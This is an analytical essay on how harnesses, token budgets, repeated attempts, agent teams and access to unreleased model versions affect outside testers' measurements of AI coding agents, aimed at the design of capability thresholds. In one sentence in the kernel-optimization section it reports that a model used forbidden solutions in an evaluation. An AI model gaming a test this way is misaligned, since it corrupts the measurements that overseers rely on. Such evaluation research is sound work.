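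Codex follows nearly the same cycle as ReAct but has a better file-editing tool and a much more elaborate prompt. An agent in Claude Code might start a subagent to find every place where the program handles passwords, then read the findings and make the edit itself. Claude Code's prompt is long too. Liu and Han found that it sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. OpenAI and Anthropic have also optimised these products for their own models, whereas METR has not tuned ReAct or Triframe to any one company's models.

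### Commercial harnesses against simple ones

In February 2026 METR tested whether this work improves performance. It had already measured Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so it ran Opus 4.5 again in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the time horizons. To see how much the comparison depended on the particular tasks, it used bootstrap samples, which are random redraws of the existing results in which some tasks appear more than once and others not at all.

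Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would give, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant, though the GPT-5 result leans towards Triframe, METR's own harness. The percentages measure how often one harness came out ahead, not by how much, so there could still be a moderate difference in either direction.

METR looked for faults that might have lowered the commercial harnesses' scores. It found correct answers that the grading code had rejected over spaces or line breaks, and rescored them. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed the result. METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model that may be better suited to Codex, but doubted that using it would more than double the time horizon. An increase smaller than that could still matter a good deal to a coding trigger. Earlier tests with Claude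 Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had also shown no major improvements over METR's harnesses.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compares two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger benchmark related to Terminal-Bench. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. Each model's scores differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, and with only 50 tasks, even that difference could be due to chance.

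The number of tokens per solved task differed far more between harnesses. Qwen used about 28,000 in Goose and 1.15 million in OpenCode, roughly 40 times as many, and the ratio for MiniMax was similar. Some of this gap probably comes from differences in how tokens were counted, which Vats and Golev list among the likely causes. Goose's total is about 750 tokens per turn, which is very little for an agent that resends its history with every call. In Liu and Han's study, which calculated costs from list prices, the most expensive harness cost at most four times as much as the cheapest.

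Liu and Han also addressed a weakness in most harness comparisons. Agents behave differently each time they run, so two scores can differ even if nothing has changed. They cite a study in which the scores of ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified varied by up to six points. They therefore reran the same model in the same harness as a baseline. On the 45 hardest tasks they used from SWE-bench Verified, swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Swapping the model changed 26%.

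Liu and Han also ran four of their seven models on the remaining, easier tasks. The table shows the percentages solved, averaged where they ran the test twice.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1 | 93.1 | 93.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 83.4 | 81.8 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.2 | 79.3 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.7 | 70.9 | 66.6 |

The row for Opus 5.5 is the most relevant to outside testing, because it compares a recent Anthropic model in Anthropic's own harness with the same model in two free alternatives. Claude Code's lead of about two points is not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and the 90% interval runs from roughly zero to four. Claude Code had no lead on the 45 hardest tasks, where the model solved 36, 37 and 36 in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with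 OpenCode. Liu and Han also removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, then its command line, and then replaced Claude Code with a year-old release. After each change, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its normal result on the 45.

They did find large effects for particular pairs of model and harness, such as OpenCode's deficit with Qwen3.8-27B. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks over two runs. So a tester who picks the best harness for one model could be using a poor one for the next.

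Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern on 642 repaired tasks from SWE-bench Pro. They ran three open-weight models in mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi, another small harness. The gap between the best and worst harness was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The harness explained 0.3% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the task 32%.

The differences were small partly because the tasks were too easy. GLM-5.3 solved about 96% of them, so no harness could have added more than about four points. On the 51 hardest tasks, GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 in every harness, but Kimi K3's score ranged from 41 to 45 and Inkling's from 21 to 32. SWE-bench Verified has the same limitation for judging a coding trigger, since only about 45 of its tasks would take a person more than an hour. A harness might well matter more in work that lasts days.

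### A score that nearly doubled

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code and data. The agent has to install the software, run it and answer questions about the output. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an independent project, tested every model on it with its own harness, CORE-Agent, and reported a score of 42% for Claude Opus 4.5.

About a week later, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the project that the same model did far better in Claude Code. The project checked and got 78%, as it reports in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. It then graded eight more answers as correct after reading them and dropped one task because a dataset had gone offline, which raised the score to 95%.

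The harness accounts for only the rise from 42% to 78%. The last 17 points come from fixing the test. Because the project regraded the Claude Code run, the 95% score can't fairly be compared with the original 42%. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) later introduced a corrected version of the benchmark.

The effect varied widely among Anthropic's models, as these scores from before the grading fixes show.

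| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 42% | almost −10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +36 |

With CORE-Agent, the newer Opus model appeared to be nine points worse than the older one. A government that relied on this leaderboard would have seen a decline when there was a large improvement. Once the project knew about the problem, it corrected the score in days, because Claude Code is available to everyone. An outside tester had therefore under-elicited the model, but outsiders could close the gap.

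In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Jason Starace found that the choice of harness changed scores by up to 28 points. This is weaker evidence about coding because GAIA consists of general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace compared ReAct with two more structured harnesses, one with separate planning, acting and rating roles and another that wrote a complete plan before doing anything. The 28-point difference is for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder of two levels, excluding runs affected by a software defect. If those runs are counted as failures, the difference falls to 14 points. For GPT-5.5, the difference at that level was only 6 points.

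The models also ran without their reasoning modes, which a tester seeking maximum performance would normally turn on. ReAct had different tools from the other harnesses, so its results don't isolate the effect of the loop's structure. The planning-and-rating harness was inspired by Triframe but works differently, so METR's version might not have the same advantage.

### Anthropic's experimental harness

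Outsiders can use or build all the harnesses discussed so far. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a rare look at a harness that the company was trying out internally, in a test of speeding up kernels, the small programs that carry out an AI model's core arithmetic on a chip. Faster kernels make models cheaper to train and run, so this task is directly useful for AI research.

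Opus 4.6 achieved a best speedup of 190× with Anthropic's standard harness and 427× with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a 4× speedup represents about one hour of human work, 200× about eight hours and 300× about 40 hours. The harness alone therefore raised the best result from just under eight hours of human work to more than 40. Anthropic took this as a sign of some "capability overhang", meaning ability that the model was not using with its current tools.

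Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview lets us compare this effect with the progress between models. It lists a best speedup of 399× with the standard harness. The human times below are rough interpolations between Anthropic's marks, on logarithmic scales.

| Model | Harness | Best speedup | Approximate human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Standard | 252× | 20 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 190× | just under 8 hours |
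| Claude Opus 4.6 | Experimental | 427× | more than 40 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Standard | 399× | more than 40 hours |

If the results are taken at face value, the experimental harness improved performance by about one model generation. Someone with only the standard harness would have had to wait for Mythos Preview to see the performance Anthropic could already get from Opus 4.6 with the experimental one.

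There are good reasons not to put too much weight on this. It is a single task, and the speedups are the best of many runs. Anthropic ran each of these evaluations 30 times and reported the highest score for most of them, so one lucky run can set the figure. Opus 4.5 scored higher than its successor in the same harness, which suggests that luck plays a large part. Converting speedups into hours makes this worse. Between 200× and 300×, the interpolation is

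human hours ≈ 8 × (speedup / 200)^3.97

so a result that is 10% faster counts as about 46% more human work. Opus 4.6 also used forbidden solutions in two parts of a kernel evaluation, though Anthropic believes that such problems did not affect its overall view of the model.

The experimental harness also did not change a formal decision. Anthropic had set its threshold for this task at 100×, and the model's mean score was already above that. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to decide whether Opus 4.6 could automate an entry-level researcher's job. Five of them at first said the model already could, or probably could with three months of work on harnesses and elicitation. When Anthropic asked them to clarify, all five had either been using an easier or different standard or became more pessimistic on reflection.

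The size of the effect for an outside tester is also uncertain. Both results come from Anthropic, and a capable outsider might have built a better harness than the standard one. The comparison therefore measures how much a developer can gain by going beyond its usual setup, which is probably more than the elicitation gap.

### Why the results conflict

Studies that find large effects often compare a good harness with one that is weak or badly connected to the test. Liu and Han cite a case in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. CORE-Agent clearly suited Opus 4.5 badly, though it was not broken in this way. Such results are a warning to any tester with only one harness, but they are much weaker evidence about the elicitation gap, which is the difference between the best that each side can do.

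Newer models also seem to depend less on the harness, at least for repairing software. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collected scores on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the harness, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored from 73.2% to 77.6%, a narrower range even though it covers two models. In the experiments by Fan and colleagues, the planning list and the special tools seemed to make up for things the smallest model could not do by itself, which may explain the difference.

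But the trend isn't a steady decline. The newest model gained the most from Claude Code on CORE-Bench, and on GAIA the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from structure at the harder level. *CORE-Bench is solved* suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well in Claude Code, or that detailed instructions that helped older models may hinder newer ones. In the second case, a tester would have to keep revising its harness just to avoid falling behind.

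The harness's effect probably also depends on the type of task. A harness that keeps the agent experimenting can keep raising the score on kernel optimization, because a kernel can almost always be made faster, whereas further work on a bug fix can't raise the score once the fix passes its tests. But the choice of harness doesn't make a clear difference on every task outside software repair. When Liu and Han tried DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on spreadsheet editing, the three harnesses scored within two points of one another, and on data analysis their ranking changed from one run to the next.

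Commercial harnesses have not made agents reliable at AI research either. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) asked agents to improve on the baseline methods from five recent machine-learning papers. Their own agent, built on GPT-5, succeeded in one of 15 runs. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 also did well only occasionally. This is only indirect evidence about harnesses, because the models differed too.

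METR suggests another reason why the commercial products didn't win its comparison: companies build them for people who check in on the work. In METR's tests, GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. A programmer who is watching can interrupt an agent stuck in a loop, but an unattended agent without a loop detector may waste its whole budget. If this explanation is right, Claude Code and Codex are imperfect guides to what developers can achieve internally. A company that wants agents to do research overnight has good reason to build a harness for unattended work, and need not release it.

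### The dispute over METR's harnesses

People on online forums have argued for some time about whether METR's simple harnesses miss something important. Critics say companies have put so much work into products such as Claude Code that it would be strange if none of it improved performance. They add that harnesses will keep getting better, so a low score today may partly reflect the limits of current tools.

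Defenders of METR reply that this work serves other purposes. Developers advertise benchmark scores when they announce new models, but the makers of Claude Code and Cursor, a commercial coding editor, generally don't advertise scores for their harnesses. METR also spent considerable effort tuning its harnesses on its own tasks. By its own measurements, they outperformed many commercial harnesses of the time, but the tuning improved performance less than waiting six months for a better model would have. Some defenders worry more about additional training, which they think could bring out abilities that no harness would.

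For public harnesses and ordinary software tasks, the newer evidence favours the view that the harness adds little. Liu and Han cite a study in which 35 successive releases of one harness, tested with a fixed model, produced no significant gain and nearly doubled token use. They also mention that Zhipu AI, which does advertise its harness, claims an advantage of 2.4 points over Claude Code. The main counterexample on coding tasks is ForgeCode, which leads Claude Code by almost 22 points on Terminal-Bench with Opus 4.6, although that figure comes from a collection of published scores, not a controlled comparison.

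The critics have a better case on private harnesses and open-ended research tasks. METR, Vats and Golev, and Liu and Han all tested publicly available software, so their results can't rule out a large advantage from a harness that a developer keeps private. The kernel result suggests that such an advantage is possible. It is also closer to the defenders' estimate than it may seem, because a harness that improves performance by one model generation gives about the same gain as waiting a few months for a better model. The two sides may disagree more about whether a few months matter than about the size of the effect.

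## The compute budget: tokens, attempts and teams of agents

Anthropic's best kernel speedups were mostly the highest of 30 runs, so they depended on how much computing power it used as well as on the harness. A developer can use more computing power on a task by letting an agent work longer, running it many times or splitting the work among many agents. At public prices, an outside tester can afford long and repeated attempts on a small set of tasks, and even a small team of agents on one large project. The biggest run a developer has described would cost an outsider millions of dollars.

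### Longer attempts

A larger token budget lets an agent read more of the code, try more ideas and recover from more mistakes. The cost can grow faster than the number of steps, because the harness sends the history back to the model every time. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the prompt, then over n steps the model reads roughly

total input = 2,000 × n² / 2

That comes to 10 million tokens for 100 steps and 160 million for 400. Actual bills grow more slowly because companies charge less for repeated text they have cached and because many harnesses shorten the history.

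The benefit usually grows more slowly than the cost. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, cite a study by Folkerts and colleagues in which the performance of hacking agents rose with the logarithm of the tokens they used, across orders of magnitude. In symbols,

score = a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

so every tenfold increase in tokens adds the same b points. Suppose b is 10. Going from one million tokens to ten million adds 10 points, and the next 10 points take another 90 million tokens. A developer with 100 times the tester's budget would score 20 points higher with the same model and harness.

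The UK's AI Security Institute has also found that tests with a fixed budget can systematically underestimate agents, especially newer ones. According to its *Optimal stopping* (2026), some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) suggests that newer models might be different because some of them keep improving even when they use far more computing power on a task than they ever did in training. A budget that was generous for last year's models may therefore be too small for this year's.

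For coding, the evidence is more mixed. In METR's test of Claude Code, raising the budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed Opus 4.5's result. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that using more tokens on SWE-bench did not reliably lead to more success. This is weaker evidence about budgets, since an agent may use a lot of tokens because it is stuck.

The same paper found that the time a task takes a human is a poor guide to how many tokens an agent needs. About 7% of the tasks that experts rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. A tester who sets token budgets by human time will stop the agent before it finishes some of these tasks.

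*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that try to improve another model by training it, which is close to the work a coding trigger is meant to detect. When the goal was a better score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the first half of the token budget added 51.8 points and the second half added 9.8. On harder goals, the agents plateaued and spent the additional tokens refining their initial strategy, even when the task called for a different one. A fresh attempt might have started with a better strategy, so several shorter attempts may sometimes use tokens better than one long one.

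### When a flat curve misleads

Testers usually judge whether a budget was large enough by looking for a plateau, where more tokens no longer raise the score. METR plots the score at each level of token use, counting runs that have not finished by that level as failures. If the curve flattens well before the limit, the budget was probably sufficient. A sudden rise at the end suggests that agents rushed to submit something as their tokens ran out. The curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, so METR ran the test again with 32 million.

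A new run with a larger budget is better evidence than the curve alone, because existing runs can only simulate smaller budgets. Even that simulation is imperfect, because METR's setup showed agents how many tokens they had left, and an agent given 8 million tokens may pace itself differently from one given 2 million.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) simulated token limits from 10,000 to 5 million on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens hardly improved one model's score, even though that model hit the limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed. The paper concludes that the model was simply verbose.

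That may be right, but doubling a budget is a small step on a logarithmic scale. With b = 10, as in the example above, doubling the tokens adds only 3 points and quadrupling them adds 6. On 100 tasks with a success rate near 50% and one attempt at each, the standard error is 5 points, so a tester could easily mistake a slow, steady rise for a plateau. METR's fourfold increase is a stronger check than a doubling, but it does not show what would happen at 800 million tokens.

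Models also level off at different points. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), most models gained little on Cybench after about 50 tool calls, but DeepSeek V4 Flash was still solving new tasks after 800. A tool-call limit based on the other models would have missed those successes. In the same paper, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score on a set of defensive security tasks while using fewer tokens than some lower-scoring models.

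Finally, the curve will flatten if agents stop because they wrongly believe they are done. A larger budget won't help then until the tester changes the stopping rule. Time limits can also distort results. Vats and Golev stopped every run after 15 minutes, and 15 of the 100 runs with OpenCode failed because they ran out of time. Kirgis and colleagues recommend reading the logs, which helps a tester tell such cases apart from a real limit on the model's ability.

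### More attempts

Another way to use a larger budget is to run the same agent on the same task many times. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is called pass@k. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts, and a 96% chance in 30.

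This only helps if someone can recognise the correct answer. A person who picks one of 30 answers at random will be right 10% of the time, no more often than with a single attempt. An imperfect checker falls somewhere in between. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is then

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 69%

and no number of attempts can raise the final success rate above that.

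The formula also overestimates success when p is an average over tasks of different difficulty. The last column of the table shows an agent that still averages 10%, but succeeds 20% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half.

| Attempts | Perfect checker | Checker accepts 5% of wrong answers | No checker | Perfect checker, half the tasks impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
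| 10 | 65% | 55% | 10% | 45% |
| 30 | 96% | 68% | 10% | 50% |

Real agents are probably closer to the last column than the first, since GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its time horizon.

Coding is well suited to repeated attempts because a computer can run tests on each answer. Kernel optimization is even better suited because a program can compare each kernel's output with that of a slow but trusted version, time the ones that pass and keep the fastest. But the tests have to be good, and the audit that found insufficient tests for 31% of SWE-bench passes suggests that they often aren't.

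A benchmark's hidden tests also give the tester a better way to check solutions than a developer would have in everyday work, where tests for a new feature may not exist yet. In AI research, checking an idea can require an expensive training run. An outside tester's pass@k may therefore overstate how much a developer could gain from repeated attempts at real work.

Repeated attempts matter for a coding trigger because the time horizon is based on the average success rate of single attempts. The invented agent from earlier, with a two-hour horizon and β = 0.6, has a 6.7% chance of completing a task about 42 hours long in one attempt. Ten independent attempts would raise its chance of at least one success to 50%. The real gain would be much smaller, because this calculation assumes that the agent has the same chance on every task of a given length. Still, a trigger that does not specify the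 number of attempts leaves a lot of room for disagreement about whether a model has reached it.

### Teams of agents

A team of agents can divide a large task and build on finished parts, whereas separate attempts each start from nothing. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux operating system's kernel. They used 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens, which cost just under $20,000.

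The harness was simple. It restarted each agent as soon as its session ended, and agents claimed tasks by writing a file to a shared folder. This worked well while there were many separate tests to fix, since each agent could choose a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile Linux, which was effectively a single task. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with the new one, so each agent could look for different bugs.

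Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the environment, because agents will solve the wrong problem if the checker isn't nearly perfect. Even so, the project seemed to reach the limit of the model's ability. New features often broke old ones, and the compiled programs ran slowly. The model also made a large difference. Opus 4.5 had been able to build a working compiler, but not one that could compile any real large project.

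Anthropic used a larger team, with dozens of agents and a researcher giving direction, to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. This meant rewriting the proof in Lean, a programming language, so that a computer could check it line by line, which makes it partly a coding task. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports 13 million lines of code and 29,500 intermediate theorems after 11 days. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded only after moving to a platform that kept a shared map of what remained to be proved.

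*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run with 1,000 agents and no researcher steering them. It took 28.7 hours and used a third as many output tokens as the first. The agents also had a newer model and 47 proved lemmas from the first run, so the larger team alone does not explain the improvement. The harness used general tools that outsiders also have, such as a shared database and the version-control system Git, but running it was harder. More than half of the trial runs with 100 agents on a single machine had to stop or restart, so Anthropic gave each of the 1,000 agents its own virtual machine.

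OpenAI's run on the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, was larger still. OpenAI says it used 10,000 agents (TechSpot, *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest*, 2026). *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's figures for time and tokens.

| Run | Agents | Duration | Output tokens | Approximate cost |
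|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 16 | 2 weeks | 140 million | $20,000, including input |
| Fermat, first run | Dozens | 11 days | 6 billion | $240,000 for output alone |
| Fermat, second run | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | 2 billion | $80,000 for output alone |
| Navier–Stokes | 10,000 | 88 hours | 130 billion | $6.5 million for output alone |

The last three costs are rough estimates of what an outsider would pay for that many tokens today. They use Claude Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens and $50 for GPT-6 Astra, which is the price Willison's estimate implies. OpenAI worked on several problems at once, and Willison puts the cost of the output for all of them at $15 million. Input tokens could add a lot to these figures. The compiler agents read about 14 tokens for every one they wrote, and at that ratio the input for the first Fermat run would cost another $690,000 before any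 discount for cached text.

An outside tester could afford to repeat the compiler project. A well-funded government institute could perhaps pay for something like the Fermat runs once or twice a year, but the Navier–Stokes run is probably too expensive for routine testing. These are small sums for the developers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $15 million in a little over three hours.

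It is less clear how much a tester would miss by not running large teams. Proofs suit large teams unusually well because they split into many small statements and Lean checks every step. Most software projects have much weaker checks. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, but struggle when they must cooperate as equals without a clear hierarchy. The 1,000-agent team had one leader and 999 helpers. A coding project that is hard to divide between a leader and helpers may gain little from a team that size.

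### What a 100-task suite would cost

The example below shows how these choices affect the cost of running a suite of 100 coding tasks on Claude Fable 5.2. The model costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. The example uses the compiler project's ratio of input to output tokens and ignores discounts for cached text.

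| | Modest | Thorough | Developer-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per attempt | 2 million | 20 million | 200 million |
| Output tokens per attempt | 140,000 | 1.4 million | 14 million |
| Cost per attempt | $21.60 | $216 | $2,160 |
| Attempts per task | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Total for 100 tasks | $2,160 | $108,000 | $2.16 million |

The modest budget is realistic for ordinary tests. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) cites an average cost of $26.54 and an average time of 45 minutes per task for the model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. In Vats and Golev's study, the combination of model and harness that used the most tokens needed about 1.5 million per solved task, including tokens used on failures. The developer-scale budget gives each task as many tokens as the entire compiler project.

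The developer-scale total is 1,000 times the modest one. If scores rose by 10 points with every tenfold increase in tokens per attempt, attempts 100 times longer would add 20 points, and making ten attempts per task could add more. If the model's scores had already levelled off, longer attempts would add nothing. A tester can find out cheaply by running a small sample of tasks at the larger budget, which would cost $21,600 for ten tasks with one attempt each.

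Testers can also save money by repeating some tasks less often than others. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a method that keeps sampling only where the result is still uncertain. In an example with 200 items and ten repeats of each, it cut the number of runs by 57% to 97% without changing the overall conclusions. If the smallest of these savings carried over, the thorough budget would fall from $108,000 to about $46,000. The method reduces the cost of measuring an average but not the cost of a single long attempt, and it helps less when a tester wants many attempts in order to find one rare success.

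Some tasks require spending on computing power as well as tokens. In one biology project, Anthropic let Claude spend up to $10,000 per target molecule on rented computing power. Anthropic acknowledges in *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) that this is more than the vast majority of protein designers could afford. Coding tasks that involve training AI models could have similar costs. At $10,000 per task, renting the hardware for one attempt at each of 100 such tasks would cost $1 million, far more than the tokens in the modest and thorough budgets.

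### Falling prices

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching any particular score falls by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. If this rate applied to the coding suite, a score that costs $2.16 million today would cost about $166,000 in a year and $13,000 in two. The cost would fall to the thorough budget of $108,000 after about 14 months.

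Roodman and Bye find that the cost of reaching a given score falls fastest just after AI first reaches it, at 75-fold per year, and that the decline slows to 4.7-fold per year two years later. The same twentyfold drop would take about eight months at the first rate and 23 months at the second. The estimates come from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games (Roodman 2026, *The plunging price of thought*), so they may not hold for long coding tasks.

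Other ways of measuring prices show much slower declines. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, roughly halving annually. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Epoch AI looks for the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, while Zhu's price per task reflects what buyers pay as they move to models that use more tokens. A tester who must always examine the newest model is in much the same position as Zhu's buyers.

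Most of the price decline that Epoch AI measures also doesn't make today's best model cheaper to test. In its main example, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a science test for 30 cents per question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for a small fraction of a cent. Outsiders can soon afford a level of performance that was recently the best by using a newer, cheaper model. But to find out what the newest model can do with a developer's budget, they have to pay its current price, and Fable 5.2's tokens are only 20% cheaper than its predecessor's. Developers' budgets also keep growing, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold each year.

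## The model itself: unreleased versions and fine-tunes

Even with a developer's budget, an outside tester can measure only the models it has access to. Developers hold several versions of their newest models, and outsiders usually test the one sold to the public. Good testing can bring out most of what that version can do on ordinary coding tasks, but it can't show what a newer internal model can do. This lack of access is probably the largest single cause of the elicitation gap.

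### The versions a developer may hold

| Version | How it differs | Example | Who outside can test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | Has safety training and often filters | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anyone who pays |
| Restricted release | Same model with fewer filters | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Approved organisations |
| Pre-release snapshot | An early state of a coming release | The Mythos 5.2 snapshot that METR tested | Selected testers |
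| Newer internal model | Stronger than anything on sale | The "research" Claude behind a proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Only those the developer lets in |
| Helpful-only version | Lacks the training that makes a model refuse requests | A variant of Claude Opus 5.5 | Only those the developer lets in |
| Tuned version | Has extra training on one kind of task or one codebase | A version of OpenAI's gpt-oss trained on hacking challenges | Anyone, if the developer releases it |

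The first two rows describe the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. They redirected requests in roughly one in five Terminal-Bench trials, so the average for ordinary users is a poor guide to how often a tester will be measuring the older fallback model.

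Developers use helpful-only versions to measure abilities that refusals would hide. For example, Anthropic used one to test how well Opus 5.5 could run a simulated influence campaign, according to the model's system card. Such versions matter less for coding. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) reports that gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, never refused a task in hacking tests. On one set of biology questions, though, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer.

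Outsiders know least about versions tuned to a company's own codebase. Such a version could speed up the company's research without scoring higher on a public benchmark, so even a tester with access to it might not notice the difference.

### How training ties a model to a harness

A developer can train a coding model by having it work through many tasks in a harness, or by showing it records of successful runs. The model gets better at coding, but it also learns that harness's conventions, such as how to format a tool call, how much to do in each step, and when to stop exploring and start editing. Some of these habits don't suit other harnesses.

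*DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) measured the effect with software that translates messages between a harness and a model that were not built for each other. It compared four fine-tuned open models with the two general models they were fine-tuned from. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved in one attempt.

| Model | Coding fine-tune | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
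|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | In OpenHands | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA-32B | In another setup | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | In several formats | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | None | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | In OpenHands | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

The SWE-Lego model scored 8.4% in OpenCode because OpenCode couldn't read the format of the model's tool calls, so most runs contained no usable action. SERA-32B and Nex-N1 failed completely in Claude Code until the researchers adjusted their context lengths. A tester who looked only at the scores could easily mistake such faults for a lack of ability.

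Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the drops to fine-tuning, because the original models' scores vary by fewer points between harnesses. But the original models also start with lower scores, so they have fewer points to lose. From OpenHands to mini-SWE-agent, the original Qwen3-32B lost 72% of its score, while the fine-tuned Nebius model lost 59%. The fine-tuned models' OpenHands scores were also taken from earlier reports, whereas the researchers ran the other three harnesses themselves. Part of each drop may therefore be the usual difference between a published score and an independent rerun.

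Their own training experiment is cleaner. They fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B on 576 successful runs recorded in Claude Code and then tested it in three harnesses.

| Harness | Before tuning | After tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (used in training) | 42.8 | 52.8 | +10.0 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 35.4 | 39.2 | +3.8 |
| OpenCode | 46.0 | 47.6 | +1.6 |

The gain in OpenCode is small enough to be due to chance. If a company tuned a model in a private harness, an outsider testing it in a public one might also see only a fraction of the improvement.

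These are small models, and the effect seems weaker for frontier models. In Liu and Han's comparison, Claude Opus 5.5's scores in Claude Code and two free harnesses differed by at most about two points. METR has seen a preliminary sign that different models suit different harnesses. Opus 4.5 seems to do better in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Triframe. METR originally developed Triframe for o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI model, but considers it suited to reasoning models in general. METR's main measurements used the harness that seems to suit each model better.

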